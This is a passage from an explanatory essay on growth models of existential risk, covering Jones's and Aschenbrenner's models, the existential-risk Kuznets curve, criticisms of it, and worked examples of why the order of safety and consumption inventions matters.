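| γ equal to 1 + β | constant shares in both sectors | ḡ | ḡ |
| γ below 1 + β | almost all in consumption | ḡ | slower than ḡ |

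Even when γ is above 1 + β, consumption keeps growing, whereas in Jones's Russian roulette model growth can stop altogether. The consumption sector's share of scientists shrinks towards zero, but the population grows faster than the share falls, so the number of scientists in the sector still rises. Consumption per person grows at

ḡ · [1 + β(1 + m)] / [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + m)].

With γ at 1.5, β at 0.25 and m at 1, this comes to 75% of ḡ. Jones calls the shortfall a growth drag. He calculates the ratio of actual to feasible consumption growth for a range of plausible values:

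| m | β = 0.25, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.25, γ = 2 | β = 0.10, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.10, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.56, so an economy that could have had 2% annual growth in consumption would choose about 1.1%. The reduction is larger when safety goods are less effective (a low β). The death rate then falls slowly while the value of life keeps rising, so the planner has more reason to keep moving people into safety work.

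The shift of scientists from consumption to safety can take a very long time. With γ at 1.5, β at 0.25, m at 1 and population growth of 1% a year, the consumption sector's share of scientists eventually falls by an eighth of 1% a year. At that rate, the share takes about 550 years to halve.

The death rate falls exponentially in all three cases, even those in which almost every scientist ends up working on consumption. If δ stands for the hazard rate, cumulative risk is finite for any value of γ, so civilisation always has some chance of permanent survival. The direction of research still affects how much danger people face.

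### Evidence on γ and the direction of research

Which outcome is realistic depends on the values of β and γ. Jones estimates β from data on American health care. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2% a year while health spending, after inflation, rose by 4.1% a year. The ratio of the two, about 0.29, is an upper bound because it credits all of the fall in mortality to health spending. In earlier work, Robert Hall and Jones allowed for other causes and estimated β at between 0.10 and 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. On these estimates, the planner moves research towards safety if γ is above about 1.3.

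Most of the evidence on γ comes from ordinary economic decisions. Studies of asset prices and of how much people choose to work suggest that γ is above 1, and economists in these fields often use values above 1.5. Economists also estimate γ from how readily people postpone consumption when interest rates rise. In the standard utility function, a weak response means a high γ. Hall found a weak response in 1988, as did several later studies of individual households. But Jones also cites two studies, from 2003 and 2006, that found responses strong enough to put γ below 1.

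A more direct test is to measure how the value of life changes with income. For people who are already rich, the model implies that a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by about γ%. A 2003 review of estimates from different studies found that the value of life rose less than proportionally with income, which would put γ below 1. Two studies that tracked the value of life over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which points to a γ near 2. Two studies are limited evidence, but they fit the question better because the theory concerns what happens as a society grows richer.

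Evidence from health spending also conflicts. The long rise in health's share of national income fits a γ well above 1. But Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, using oil prices to isolate changes in local income in the southern United States, found that a 1% rise in income increased hospital spending by only 0.7%. Jones replies that those changes in income were temporary and local. People may save a temporary windfall, and a richer county cannot easily change the health insurance available to its residents.

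Research has shifted as a high γ would imply. Besides the American figures, Jones reports that health's share of research spending across eight rich countries rose from around 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. He points out that health research may have followed health spending, which could have risen for other reasons. The figures also leave out research on road safety and pollution, so they do not measure all safety research.

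Consumption data also fit the theory. When Jones applies the same price index to both sectors, American health consumption per person grew by 4.67% a year between 1950 and 2009, and other consumption by 1.84%. The second rate is about 0.4 times the first, close to the stronger growth drags in his table. But the table applies to an economy that has almost finished moving its researchers into safety, and in 2007 three-quarters of American research spending still went to areas other than health. Health's share of research had grown by 2.7% a year since 1960, which raised growth in health but cannot continue once most research goes to health. The share of everything else had fallen by 0.46% a year, which Jones considers closer to its long-run rate of decline. He concludes that some of the slowdown is still to come, particularly in the production of life-saving goods.

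In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy considers the evidence consistent with societies giving safety more priority over growth as they become richer. This interpretation is reasonable for medicine, but it leaves open what happens when growth creates the danger, because Jones's model does not include this effect.

### When consumption creates the danger

Aschenbrenner (2019) keeps Jones's equations for goods and ideas but changes the one for the hazard rate:

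δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β).

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of danger, and the new exponent, ε, measures how strongly consumption increases that danger. More consumption may mean more carbon emissions, more powerful AI or more hazardous biotechnology, while safety goods include carbon abatement and locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner presents the equation as a way to formalise differential technological development, Bostrom's idea that survival depends on how fast protective technologies advance relative to dangerous ones.

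Jones used safety goods per person, but Aschenbrenner makes C and H totals for the whole economy because the climate responds to total emissions and the danger of nuclear winter depends on the total number of weapons. An economy can therefore become more dangerous just by getting bigger. If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β), and Aschenbrenner calls the exponent ε − β the scale effect. Some earlier economists had assumed that a constant percentage tax on consumption could permanently prevent each possible catastrophe, which amounts to assuming that the scale effect is zero.

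When ε is smaller than β, growth reduces danger even if the share of people working on safety never changes. Depending on γ, the planner may shift people towards safety or consumption, but the hazard rate falls exponentially either way. These results closely resemble Jones's.

When ε is larger than β, keeping the shares of workers and scientists in safety constant makes the hazard rate rise without limit. The hazard rate falls only if safety output grows more than ε/β times as fast as total consumption. If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, 2% annual growth in total consumption requires safety output to grow by more than about 2.7% a year. A planner with γ above 1 eventually achieves this by moving almost all workers and scientists into safety. The hazard rate then falls at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person, which is fast enough to give civilisation a chance of permanent survival.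 With γ at 1 or below, the planner also moves almost everyone into safety, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

There is a limit to how much faster safety output can grow. Suppose that almost everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant. Total consumption still grows at the population growth rate, n, because there are more people to feed. Safety output grows at n plus ḡ, or n(1 + m). The hazard rate can fall only if

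ε/β < 1 + m.

Otherwise even a society that devotes itself entirely to safety cannot keep up with the danger. It could survive only by letting consumption per person shrink until life was no longer worth living. Stopping population growth doesn't help for long, since the stock of safety ideas also stops growing in the long run and the hazard rate stays constant.

| Relative size of ε and β | Constant shares | Planner with γ at 1 or below | Planner with γ above 1 |
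|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | hazard falls, survival possible | hazard falls, survival possible | hazard falls, survival possible |
| ε above β, ratio below 1 + m | hazard rises without limit | catastrophe certain | hazard eventually falls, survival possible |
| Ratio above 1 + m | hazard rises without limit | catastrophe certain | catastrophe certain |

The 2019 text, a preliminary draft, reverses two signs in the formula for the value of life. The mistake affects where Aschenbrenner expects the hazard rate to settle when γ is below 1. It doesn't affect the long-run results for γ above 1, where both terms shrink to zero, or the conclusion that a lower γ makes catastrophe certain.

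If m is between 0.5 and 2, the limit on ε/β is between 1.5 and 3. Aschenbrenner considers a ratio above the limit surprisingly possible, especially because recent research finds that new ideas are getting much harder to discover, which points to a low m. He still focuses on ratios between 1 and the limit, partly because no action can secure permanent survival above the limit.

He argues that ε is probably larger than β because the danger of catastrophe seems to have risen greatly over the past century, along with output, while the share of output spent on safety has probably risen too. He found no good data on safety spending, and his evidence about danger is informed opinion, such as the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But even a rising share of spending may produce too little safety if few scientists have worked on safety ideas. With ε at 0.3 and β at 0.4, the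 hazard rate would still rise if consumption grew by 3% a year and safety output by only 2%. The historical rise in danger could therefore reflect neglected safety research instead of a positive scale effect.

### Why danger rises before it falls

With ε above β, γ above 1 and a ratio below the limit, Aschenbrenner's model produces an existential risk Kuznets curve. At first nearly everyone works in the consumption sector, and the hazard rate rises as the economy grows. As the value of life rises, the planner moves more people into safety. The hazard rate peaks when safety output grows ε/β times as fast as total consumption, and then it falls.

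The planner also takes account of the damage that consumption does:

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = β · δ · ṽ / (1 − ε · δ · ṽ).

The denominator of this fraction is the benefit of an extra unit of consumption minus the danger it adds. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 95% of workers make consumption goods today, which implies that the added danger offsets about 7% of the benefit. This share grows as the value of life rises, and in the long run the danger offsets almost all of the benefit. Jones's formula doesn't subtract this danger, so Aschenbrenner's planner has an additional reason to move workers out of the consumption sector.

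The simulation uses these values:

| Parameter or target | Value |
|---|---|
| Curvature of utility, γ | 1.5 |
| Effect of consumption on hazard, ε | 0.4 |
| Effect of safety goods on hazard, β | 0.3 |
| Discount rate, ρ | 2% a year |
| Population growth, n | 1% a year |
| Value of a life-year today | 4 years of consumption |
| Growth of consumption per person today | about 1% a year |
| Hazard rate today | about 0.1% a year |

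Aschenbrenner chose the parameters for illustration and says they are not a formal calibration. With these parameters, the hazard rate rises for centuries before it falls, and the chance of permanent survival from today is 19.3%. That chance depends heavily on the assumed hazard rate. Halving the rate at every date would raise the chance to 44%.

In the simulation, the planner moves workers into safety first and scientists only later, so the initial increase in safety output comes from using existing safety ideas more widely. This planner discounts the future at 2% a year and faces the same research conditions in both sectors. The result does not establish that someone who wanted to maximise the chance of survival should also delay safety research.

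The eventual decline in the hazard rate is also slow, and in Aschenbrenner's long-run formulas its speed depends heavily on m, the returns to research. With his values for γ, ε, β and n, the hazard rate halves about every 250 years if m is 2, every 620 years if m is 1, and every 2,500 years if m is one half. Population growth and the wealth effect are the same in all three cases, but safety technology advances more slowly when research is less productive.

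Aschenbrenner says that data from even a few centuries around the present would probably show only increasing danger. This makes the theory very difficult to test, because a world where the hazard rate follows a Kuznets curve could look identical for a long time to one where it will never fall.

### Faster growth, temporary booms and stagnation

Population growth drives economic growth in this model, so Aschenbrenner uses it to simulate changes in speed:

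| Scenario | Population growth | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1% a year | 19.3% |
| Lasting acceleration | 2% for 30 years, then 1% | 20.8% |
| Boom and bust | 2% for 40 years, 0% for 40 years, then 1% | about 19.1% |

The lasting acceleration leaves the population 35% larger than it would have been. There are more scientists, so both kinds of ideas accumulate faster and people become rich sooner. For hundreds of years the hazard rate is higher than on the steady path, and measurements taken during that time would suggest that faster growth was a mistake. But the planner also moves people into safety work sooner, and the hazard rate starts falling earlier. Over the whole future, cumulative risk is about 1.57, compared with about 1.65 on the steady path.

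The boom and bust increases danger because the economy is larger for a time and produces more dangerous goods. The economy then returns to its old path, so people do not reach the safer part of the curve any earlier. Aschenbrenner mentions a business cycle boom as a possible example, though 80 years is far longer than any business cycle. A temporary bust followed by catch-up growth slightly improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe.

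A lasting slowdown keeps civilisation at a dangerous stage for longer. Stagnation again makes eventual catastrophe certain. If the hazard rate stayed at the level assumed for today, civilisation would last 1,000 years on average.

Aschenbrenner also compares growth with patience as ways to make people care more about safety. Growth is a strong substitute for patience only if γ, the curvature of utility, is high. Once people are fairly rich, doubling consumption raises the value of a life relative to consumption by a factor of 2^(γ−1). If γ is 1.5, this has about the same effect as lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1.41%. The equivalent cut is to 1.87% if γ is 1.1, and to 1% if γ is 2.

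All of these experiments add people to the whole economy, and the planner then decides what they do. As in the one-dimensional model, the results therefore provide little evidence about a boom confined to dangerous technology, or a slowdown that leaves safety research untouched. In the two-sector model, differential technological development would mean moving scientists from consumption to safety, and Aschenbrenner's simulations never force such a move. Past research affects the choice of direction in these simulations only through the stock of ideas, so they do not test path dependence.

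### Does danger come from consumption or technology?

David Thorstad has criticised the use of the Kuznets curve in arguments about humanity's future. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) considers the view that humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and very low risk afterwards. Many arguments for making existential risk an overwhelming priority depend on a view like this, because preventing a catastrophe now achieves less if another is likely to follow soon.

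In his formula, the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose that risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about as much as 160 centuries like the present one if the period lasts two centuries, but only about three if it lasts 20. Aschenbrenner's curve spans hundreds or thousands of years, so even if its shape is right, the dangerous period may be too long to support the strongest claims about reducing risk today.

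Thorstad also doubts the curve. *Summary* (Harris 2023), an account of a later version of the paper, describes three objections. First, the worst dangers plausibly come from technology rather than consumption. The threat of bioterrorism, for example, grows with the ability to make and distribute biological materials, however much people consume. Second, more safety work may not be enough to control the danger. Further reducing the risk from asteroids, for example, would require deflection technology, which mining companies or armed forces could use in ways that make an impact more likely. Third, real societies may not act as the planner would.

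One answer to the first objection is that ideas do no harm until somebody uses them. A country may know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any, so it can make sense to let danger depend on production. This assumption works reasonably well for nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions, which require a lot of production, but badly for a pathogen that a small group could make cheaply. The spread of knowledge about how to make such a pathogen could increase danger even if total consumption never changed.

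Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, from their 2024 paper, supports a stronger reply. In it, technology itself raises the hazard rate, and the planner lowers it by giving up consumption. A Kuznets curve still appears under broad conditions, so rising wealth can reduce danger even when consumption isn't the source of it. People who are rich enough may still accept lower consumption in exchange for surveillance of dangerous materials, restrictions on research or other protection.

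But the change makes Thorstad's second objection more important. In the 2019 formula, a society with a constant population could stop the growth of danger by holding consumption constant, and any further improvement in safety would then lower the hazard rate. In the 2024 model, new technology adds danger even if consumption stays constant, and the model assumes that protection can outpace this added danger. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner count technological solutions as a separate way for progress to lower risk, but it is an empirical question whether such solutions will appear for the worst dangers.

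The objection about real behaviour applies to all of these models. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter endorses the researcher Carl Shulman's criticism that Aschenbrenner treats risk policy as a collective decision by the whole world. A single global decision-maker would have no rivals, so it would have no reason to build nuclear arsenals or rush a dangerous technology. If rivalry causes most of the danger, greater wealth may do little to reduce it.

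Aschenbrenner accepts that real policy is unlikely to match the choices of the planner in his model. He defends those choices as a rough guide to what institutions will aim for in the very long run, and as the best that even perfect institutions could do for an impatient public. This makes the model more useful for studying how impatience affects safety than for predicting what competing governments will do.

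### How much depends on the formula

The result that catastrophe may be certain whatever people do depends on the formula for the hazard rate. In Aschenbrenner's equation, one part of the hazard rate rises as a power of consumption, so it grows exponentially if consumption does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which studies scenarios of growth and extinction under advanced AI, uses milder alternatives. In one, the hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. In another, it rises with consumption but never exceeds a fixed ceiling.

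If Aschenbrenner's formula used the logarithm of consumption instead of a power, with the safety term unchanged, exponential growth in consumption would add only a constant amount to the danger term each year, while growing safety output would cut the hazard rate by a constant percentage. The hazard rate would eventually fall towards zero even if the share of people working on safety never changed. Catastrophe would no longer be certain, and there would be no need to move everyone into safety work. Nobody has data that could distinguish a power from a logarithm over centuries of growth.

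The treatment of population matters nearly as much. Aschenbrenner's hazard rate depends on total output, and his population grows for ever at a constant rate, although most forecasts expect growth to slow sharply this century. Written in amounts per person, his formula is

δ = δ̄ · N^(ε−β) · c^ε · h^(−β).

When ε is above β, population growth raises the hazard rate even if consumption per person does not rise. This produces the upper limit on ε/β. If the hazard rate depended only on consumption and safety goods per person, the population term would vanish. Society could then hold consumption per person constant, put all further progress into safety and reduce the hazard rate for any positive β.

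Some dangers probably depend on totals and others on amounts per person. A single engineered pathogen threatens everyone, but monitoring every person who could make one costs more in a larger population. A model can allow for both by replacing N^(ε−β) with N^θ and letting θ take any value. Safety progress can then overcome population growth if θ is less than β times m. This condition is easier to satisfy than Aschenbrenner's if θ is smaller than his ε − β, and harder if it is larger.

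The source of economic growth matters too. If the population is constant and productivity improves by itself in both sectors, people can keep consumption constant and use every further gain to make safety goods. The hazard rate then falls however large ε is. As before, a planner would choose this path only if γ were high enough. The path isn't possible in Aschenbrenner's model, because growth in safety ideas eventually stops when the population is constant.

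Even if the formula is right, ε and β may change. Someone who measured both exponents correctly today might find a ratio above the limit and conclude that catastrophe was inevitable, even though much more powerful safety technology could later lower the ratio. The opposite mistake is also possible if future technologies are harder to defend against than present ones. Measurements from the past century would not show which will happen.

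The wealth effect on safety is less sensitive to these changes. With γ above 1, richer people are willing to give up more consumption for survival, whether danger rises with a power of consumption, with its logarithm or with technology itself. Whether this brings lasting safety depends on how much safety they can get in exchange. In these models, a few simple assumptions about growth and preferences can also produce a dangerous period, without a detailed forecast of particular inventions.

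Treating all consumption goods as equally dangerous also leaves out a way to reduce risk. Electricity from coal may add the same amount to C as electricity from solar panels, but it harms the climate far more. A society that switches from coal to solar becomes safer without consuming less, which in Aschenbrenner's terms lowers ε. Even a society above his limit might therefore avoid both catastrophe and misery by giving up its most dangerous products and keeping the rest.

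Safety goods are equally varied. A vaccine, for example, offers no protection against nuclear war. Yet two civilisations with the same C and H have the same hazard rate in this model, even if one's safeguards match its dangers and the other's are for technologies it has not yet invented.

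## Why does the order of inventions matter?

With separate stocks of consumption technology and safety technology, research policy can change which inventions come first as well as how fast they arrive.

### Why one number is no longer enough

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's one-dimensional model, the planner's best choice at any level of technology A depends only on A and how technology will grow from then on. They call optimal policy history-independent because it doesn't depend on how civilisation reached that level. This is why, when technology jumps ahead by ten years in their simulation, the planner starts doing in 2024 what it would otherwise have done in 2034.

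Suppose that consumption technology (A) jumps ten years ahead while safety technology (B) stays where it was. Civilisation then has the A of 2034 and the B of 2024, a combination it would otherwise never have had. A planner who knew only A could no longer work out the hazard rate, or how much safety a given sacrifice would provide. Past research decisions matter because they determined how much B accompanies that A. In the simplest version of the model, the past matters only through A and B, so two civilisations with the same A and B have the same prospects even if they reached those levels in different ways.

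### Two inventions, ten years apart

Suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to A/B:

δ = 0.1% a year × A/B.

Stocks A and B both start at 1. One invention will double A and another will double B. One of these inventions arrives now and the other in ten years.

| What arrives now | Hazard rate for ten years | Cumulative hazard over the ten years | Hazard rate afterwards | Consumption during the ten years |
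|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption invention | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.1% | doubled |
| Safety invention | 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.1% | unchanged |

The chance of catastrophe during the decade is about 2% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Afterwards both civilisations have the same technology and face the same danger, so the difference of 1.5 percentage points comes entirely from the order. If later inventions give civilisation some chance of permanent survival, making the safety invention first raises that chance by about 1.5% in relative terms. The ten-year leap in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation raises the chance of survival by 1.1%. The hazard rates in both calculations are illustrative, but with these rates the order of two inventions matters about as much as a decade of general progress.

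The effect grows if the same kind of invention keeps arriving first. Suppose a new invention arrives every ten years, alternating between the two kinds. If each pair starts with the consumption invention, the hazard rate alternates between 0.2% and 0.1%, and civilisation has an 86% chance of surviving a century. If each pair starts with the safety invention, the hazard rate alternates between 0.05% and 0.1%, and the chance is 93%.

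The two civilisations also have different options in the meantime. If the danger comes from using consumption technology, the civilisation that got it first can choose not to use the new invention. It then consumes as much as before, at a hazard rate of 0.1%. To reach 0.05%, it would have to give up half of its original consumption, whereas the civilisation with the safety invention has that hazard rate without giving up any consumption. If the danger comes from knowledge, as it might with instructions for making a pathogen, the hazard rate stays at 0.2% until the safety invention arrives, even if the civilisation doesn't use the new invention.

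### The price of the safer order

Putting safety first delays the doubling of consumption by ten years. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting and how much they value the years after it.

Under log utility, doubling consumption adds log 2, or about 0.69, to each year's utility, however rich people already are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set consumption, C, equal to 1 at the point where life is no better than death, so log C is also the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

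Suppose that this value starts at 4, as in their simulation, that consumption stays constant once both inventions have arrived, and that the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. With the consumption invention first, the planner gains the equivalent of about 6.0 years of initial consumption during the decade. This figure allows for discounting and for the greater chance of dying before the decade is over. The extra risk of losing everything after the decade costs 2.7 years of consumption. This planner prefers consumption first. The discount rate changes the answer:

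| Discount rate | Gain during the decade from consumption first | Loss after the decade | Safety first is better if a life-year is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 13.7 years of consumption |
| 2% | 6.0 | 2.7 | 9.1 years of consumption |
| 1% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 4.4 years of consumption |
| 0.5% | 6.4 | 11.0 | 2.1 years of consumption |

A lower discount rate hardly changes the gain, because the gain arrives within ten years, but it makes the loss much larger. At a rate of 1%, the two orders are nearly equal for people who value a life-year at 4 years of consumption. At 0.5%, inventing safety technology first is clearly better.

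Initial wealth also matters, but its effect is weak under log utility, where the curvature of utility is 1. If people value a life-year at 6 years of consumption, the figure Jones uses for Americans, and the discount rate is 2%, they would have to start about 21 times richer for safety first to become the better order. With a curvature of 2 and the utility function Jones fits to the same figure, they would have to start only about 8% richer, a difference that a few years of ordinary growth would make up.

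A person who cared only about survival would choose safety first at any level of wealth. The planner's calculation shows why others might reasonably disagree, particularly in a poor society where doubled consumption means better food and housing. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the civilisation that gets rich first might spend some of its extra income on protection, which would narrow the gap in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that even people who care only about survival should often support measures against risk only when these are well targeted and slow general technological progress very little. A measure that brings the safety invention forward without delaying the consumption invention meets both conditions.

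### When safety follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of a harmful acceleration. The hazard rate is

δ = A · x, with A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here x is no longer a choice about consumption. It stands for policies and tools that make the world safer on a fixed timetable, regardless of what happens to A. They show that raising k from below 1 to above 1 takes cumulative risk from a finite number to infinity. With k at 0.5, for instance,

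X = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(−1.5) dt = 2,

which leaves a 14% chance of permanent survival. With k at 1.5, the exponent inside the integral becomes −0.5, the integral is infinite, and catastrophe is certain.

When technology grows faster, civilisation still spends less time at each level of A, so the benefit of a balanced acceleration remains. But it reaches each level with less developed safeguards. With k at 0.5, A reaches 10 at t = 99, when x is 0.0001. With k at 1.5, A reaches 10 at about t = 3.6, when x is still 0.046. Technology moves through that level about 65 times as fast, but the hazard rate is about 464 times as high, so each unit of progress around A = 10 carries about seven times as much risk as with k at 0.5.

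The result reverses if safeguards follow technology instead. On the original path, x is equal to A^(−4). Suppose that this relation continues to hold when A speeds up, so that x falls faster too. The acceleration then does a great deal of good:

| Growth of A | What safety follows | Cumulative risk | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | either | 2 | 14% |
| k = 1.5 | the calendar | infinite | none |
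| k = 1.5 | technology | 0.29 | 75% |
| A never grows | the calendar | 1 | 37% |
| A never grows | technology | infinite | none |

Stagnation in A is fatal in the one-dimensional model, but it is the safest of the three speeds when safety improves with calendar time. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether safeguards keep improving during it.

Real safeguards are probably a mixture. Some should speed up along with biology, because better laboratory tools help people detect new diseases as well as create them. Others, such as a treaty or an experienced inspectorate, may take a decade or more to establish however fast the laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the fixed timetable as one extreme. The other extreme is the planner who adjusts safety policy in response to A.

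A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related objection to choosing only between fast and slow growth. Society could keep growth the same but spend a larger share of its resources on safety, which would flatten the curve of risk instead of moving civilisation along it more quickly. The commenter thinks people worried about existential risk are mostly trying to do this already. Clancy makes a similar distinction in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, where the alternative to accelerating science is to put the effort into other goals, rather than to slow science down.

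### Differential technological development

Differential technological development, which Aschenbrenner's equation formalises, is older than the growth models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described it as trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He wanted defences against destructive nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could build nanotechnology weapons. In biotechnology, he favoured working early on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible. He returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

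Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies. They recommend changing the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of the ways one can reduce the risk from another. Protection can come from safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology, from defensive technologies, which limit the harm without modifying it, or from substitutes, which do the same job with less danger. Carbon capture at a coal plant is a safety technology, and solar power is a substitute for the plant. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name but keeps the central idea.

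Safety and defensive technologies add to stock B, whereas a substitute makes stock A itself less dangerous. In a forum post, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and his co-authors see merit in defining technology to include methods, techniques and the design of institutions as well as equipment.

Sandberg, in a book chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, explains why people might try to change the order of inventions instead of banning the worst ones. He starts from the technology completion conjecture, Bostrom's hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. If that is even roughly true, a ban only postpones a dangerous invention, but people can still influence how prepared the world is when it arrives.

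Sandberg's examples of bans give the conjecture some support. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because their materials are hard to make, while online file sharing survived years of prosecution. None of the bans he reviews was fully effective, and he expects that somebody will eventually develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide.

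Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks that Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, since most people find a lock worth having even though it doesn't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, without a legal ban. The worked example gives some support for delay. If the consumption invention is going to arrive first, holding it back by a year removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, exactly as much as bringing the safety invention forward by a year, but it also loses a year of doubled consumption.

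Speeding up protective technology is also easier to organise than delaying dangerous technology. Preventing a dangerous technology requires every capable group to refrain from developing it, whereas a protective one needs only one willing funder. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that coordinating a delay of all the risky technologies may be hard. Sandberg adds that researchers readily move to where there is new funding and strongly resist losing what they have, so funding a new field usually meets less opposition than closing an old one.

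A different order of inventions could in principle have mattered a great deal in the past. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. This is scientifically plausible, since there are records of smallpox inoculation in China from 1549. It is weaker evidence that anyone at the time could have known which research to speed up.

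Solar power is better evidence that deliberate effort can change timing. At first it cost far more than fossil fuels, but governments and companies kept investing, and the price of a solar module fell by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative production. Solar power arrived long after the technology it replaces, which fits Sandbrink and colleagues' claim that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. In the A/B model, too, getting safety technology a year sooner removes a year of exposure, even if the danger has existed for decades.

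Preparation for quantum computers comes closer to the ideal order. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, and cryptographers are developing replacements before such a machine exists. But this threat is unusually easy to define in advance, and the replacements address it directly.

### Which inventions protect?

Many inventions belong to both stocks of ideas, A and B, which makes them hard to classify in practice. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that this seemingly defensive system might make a country more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation, and that this could provoke its rival. Weapons that guarantee retaliation can destroy a country but may also prevent war. A vaccine can have an offensive use if an attacker keeps it from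 the other side. Nielsen still considers vaccines protective on balance, but he uses these examples to show that informed people often confidently classify the same technology in opposite ways.

Judgements about which technologies should come first can change greatly, as they have for advanced AI. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology and humanity would have to face the risks of superintelligence at some point anyway. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* favours delaying AI, at least for a time, because it is probably the most dangerous of the coming technologies and research in the meantime could make it safer.

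Both positions can follow from the same principle, as some invented figures show. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it comes first but only 5% if people have longer to prepare, and another technology carries a 4% risk by itself but 1% if safe AI is already there to help. The chance of surviving both is then 89% with AI first and 91% with AI second. If the other technology's risk is instead 8%, falling to 2% with AI's help, AI first is slightly better, at 88% against 87%. The two sides disagree about how much safer AI would become through waiting, compared with how much it would reduce other risks, and nobody has reliable estimates of either.

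In some well-known cases, people have failed to foresee the effects of new inventions or research. Hiram Maxim predicted that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

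Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes much easier than this. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, people could tell they would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Research that makes a dangerous virus more transmissible could obviously lead to accidents and misuse. Steady trends also help, and slow adoption gives people time to observe the harm and design safeguards, as they did with cars.

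In the worked example, funders have to choose correctly more than two times out of three to lower risk on average. Starting from a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, an invention that doubles B lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points, while one that doubles the danger instead raises it by 0.1 percentage points. That accuracy seems achievable for fire-resistant building materials or aircraft safety, which Nielsen accepts as clear cases, but it may not be for the long-run effects of brain implants or geoengineering.

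Nielsen is unsure whether the category is defined well enough to guide such long-range choices. He suggests repeated, independent reviews of what counts as protective, perhaps using prediction markets, and more historical study of inventions that turned out differently than people expected. He also considers waiting until a problem is close and well understood. This would avoid some mistakes, but in the two-invention example, each year without the safety invention after the danger arrives adds another 0.1 percentage points of risk.

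Protection also has to cover the right dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology in a world where governments regulate AI only lightly, because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. A single ratio of A to B doesn't show this problem. If the hazard rate of 0.1% consists of two unrelated dangers of 0.05% each, a perfect defence against one only halves the total, and further research on that defence adds nothing. The paper does allow that a defensive approach could remove some of the risks. In these models that would still be worthwhile, because removing any danger lowers cumulative risk.

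Even a well-chosen safeguard can fail if it arrives after people have formed habits that it doesn't fit. In the 1960s, the United States began to require electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg cites this as an example of a common lesson in security engineering, that protection works better when designers build it in from the start.

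### Safety work that speeds up the danger

Research on protection can also help people build the thing it is supposed to protect against. Sandberg discusses self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which could stop a disease before it reaches humans but would require making and releasing a transmissible virus. He prefers versions that don't rely on viruses, or whose genetic changes cannot be inherited. One of his conditions for using this whole approach is that people can make the protective technology itself safe.

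The A/B formula gives a simple test for such spillovers. If a research programme doubles B and raises A by 30% as a side effect, the hazard rate falls by 35%. If both double, the rate doesn't change. In 2002, Bostrom likewise described developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security. He added that they may still bring other benefits, and in the model they do, because people are richer at the same level of danger.

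For timing, what matters is which invention the programme brings forward by more. Suppose that without it the consumption invention would arrive in year 10 and the safety invention in year 20:

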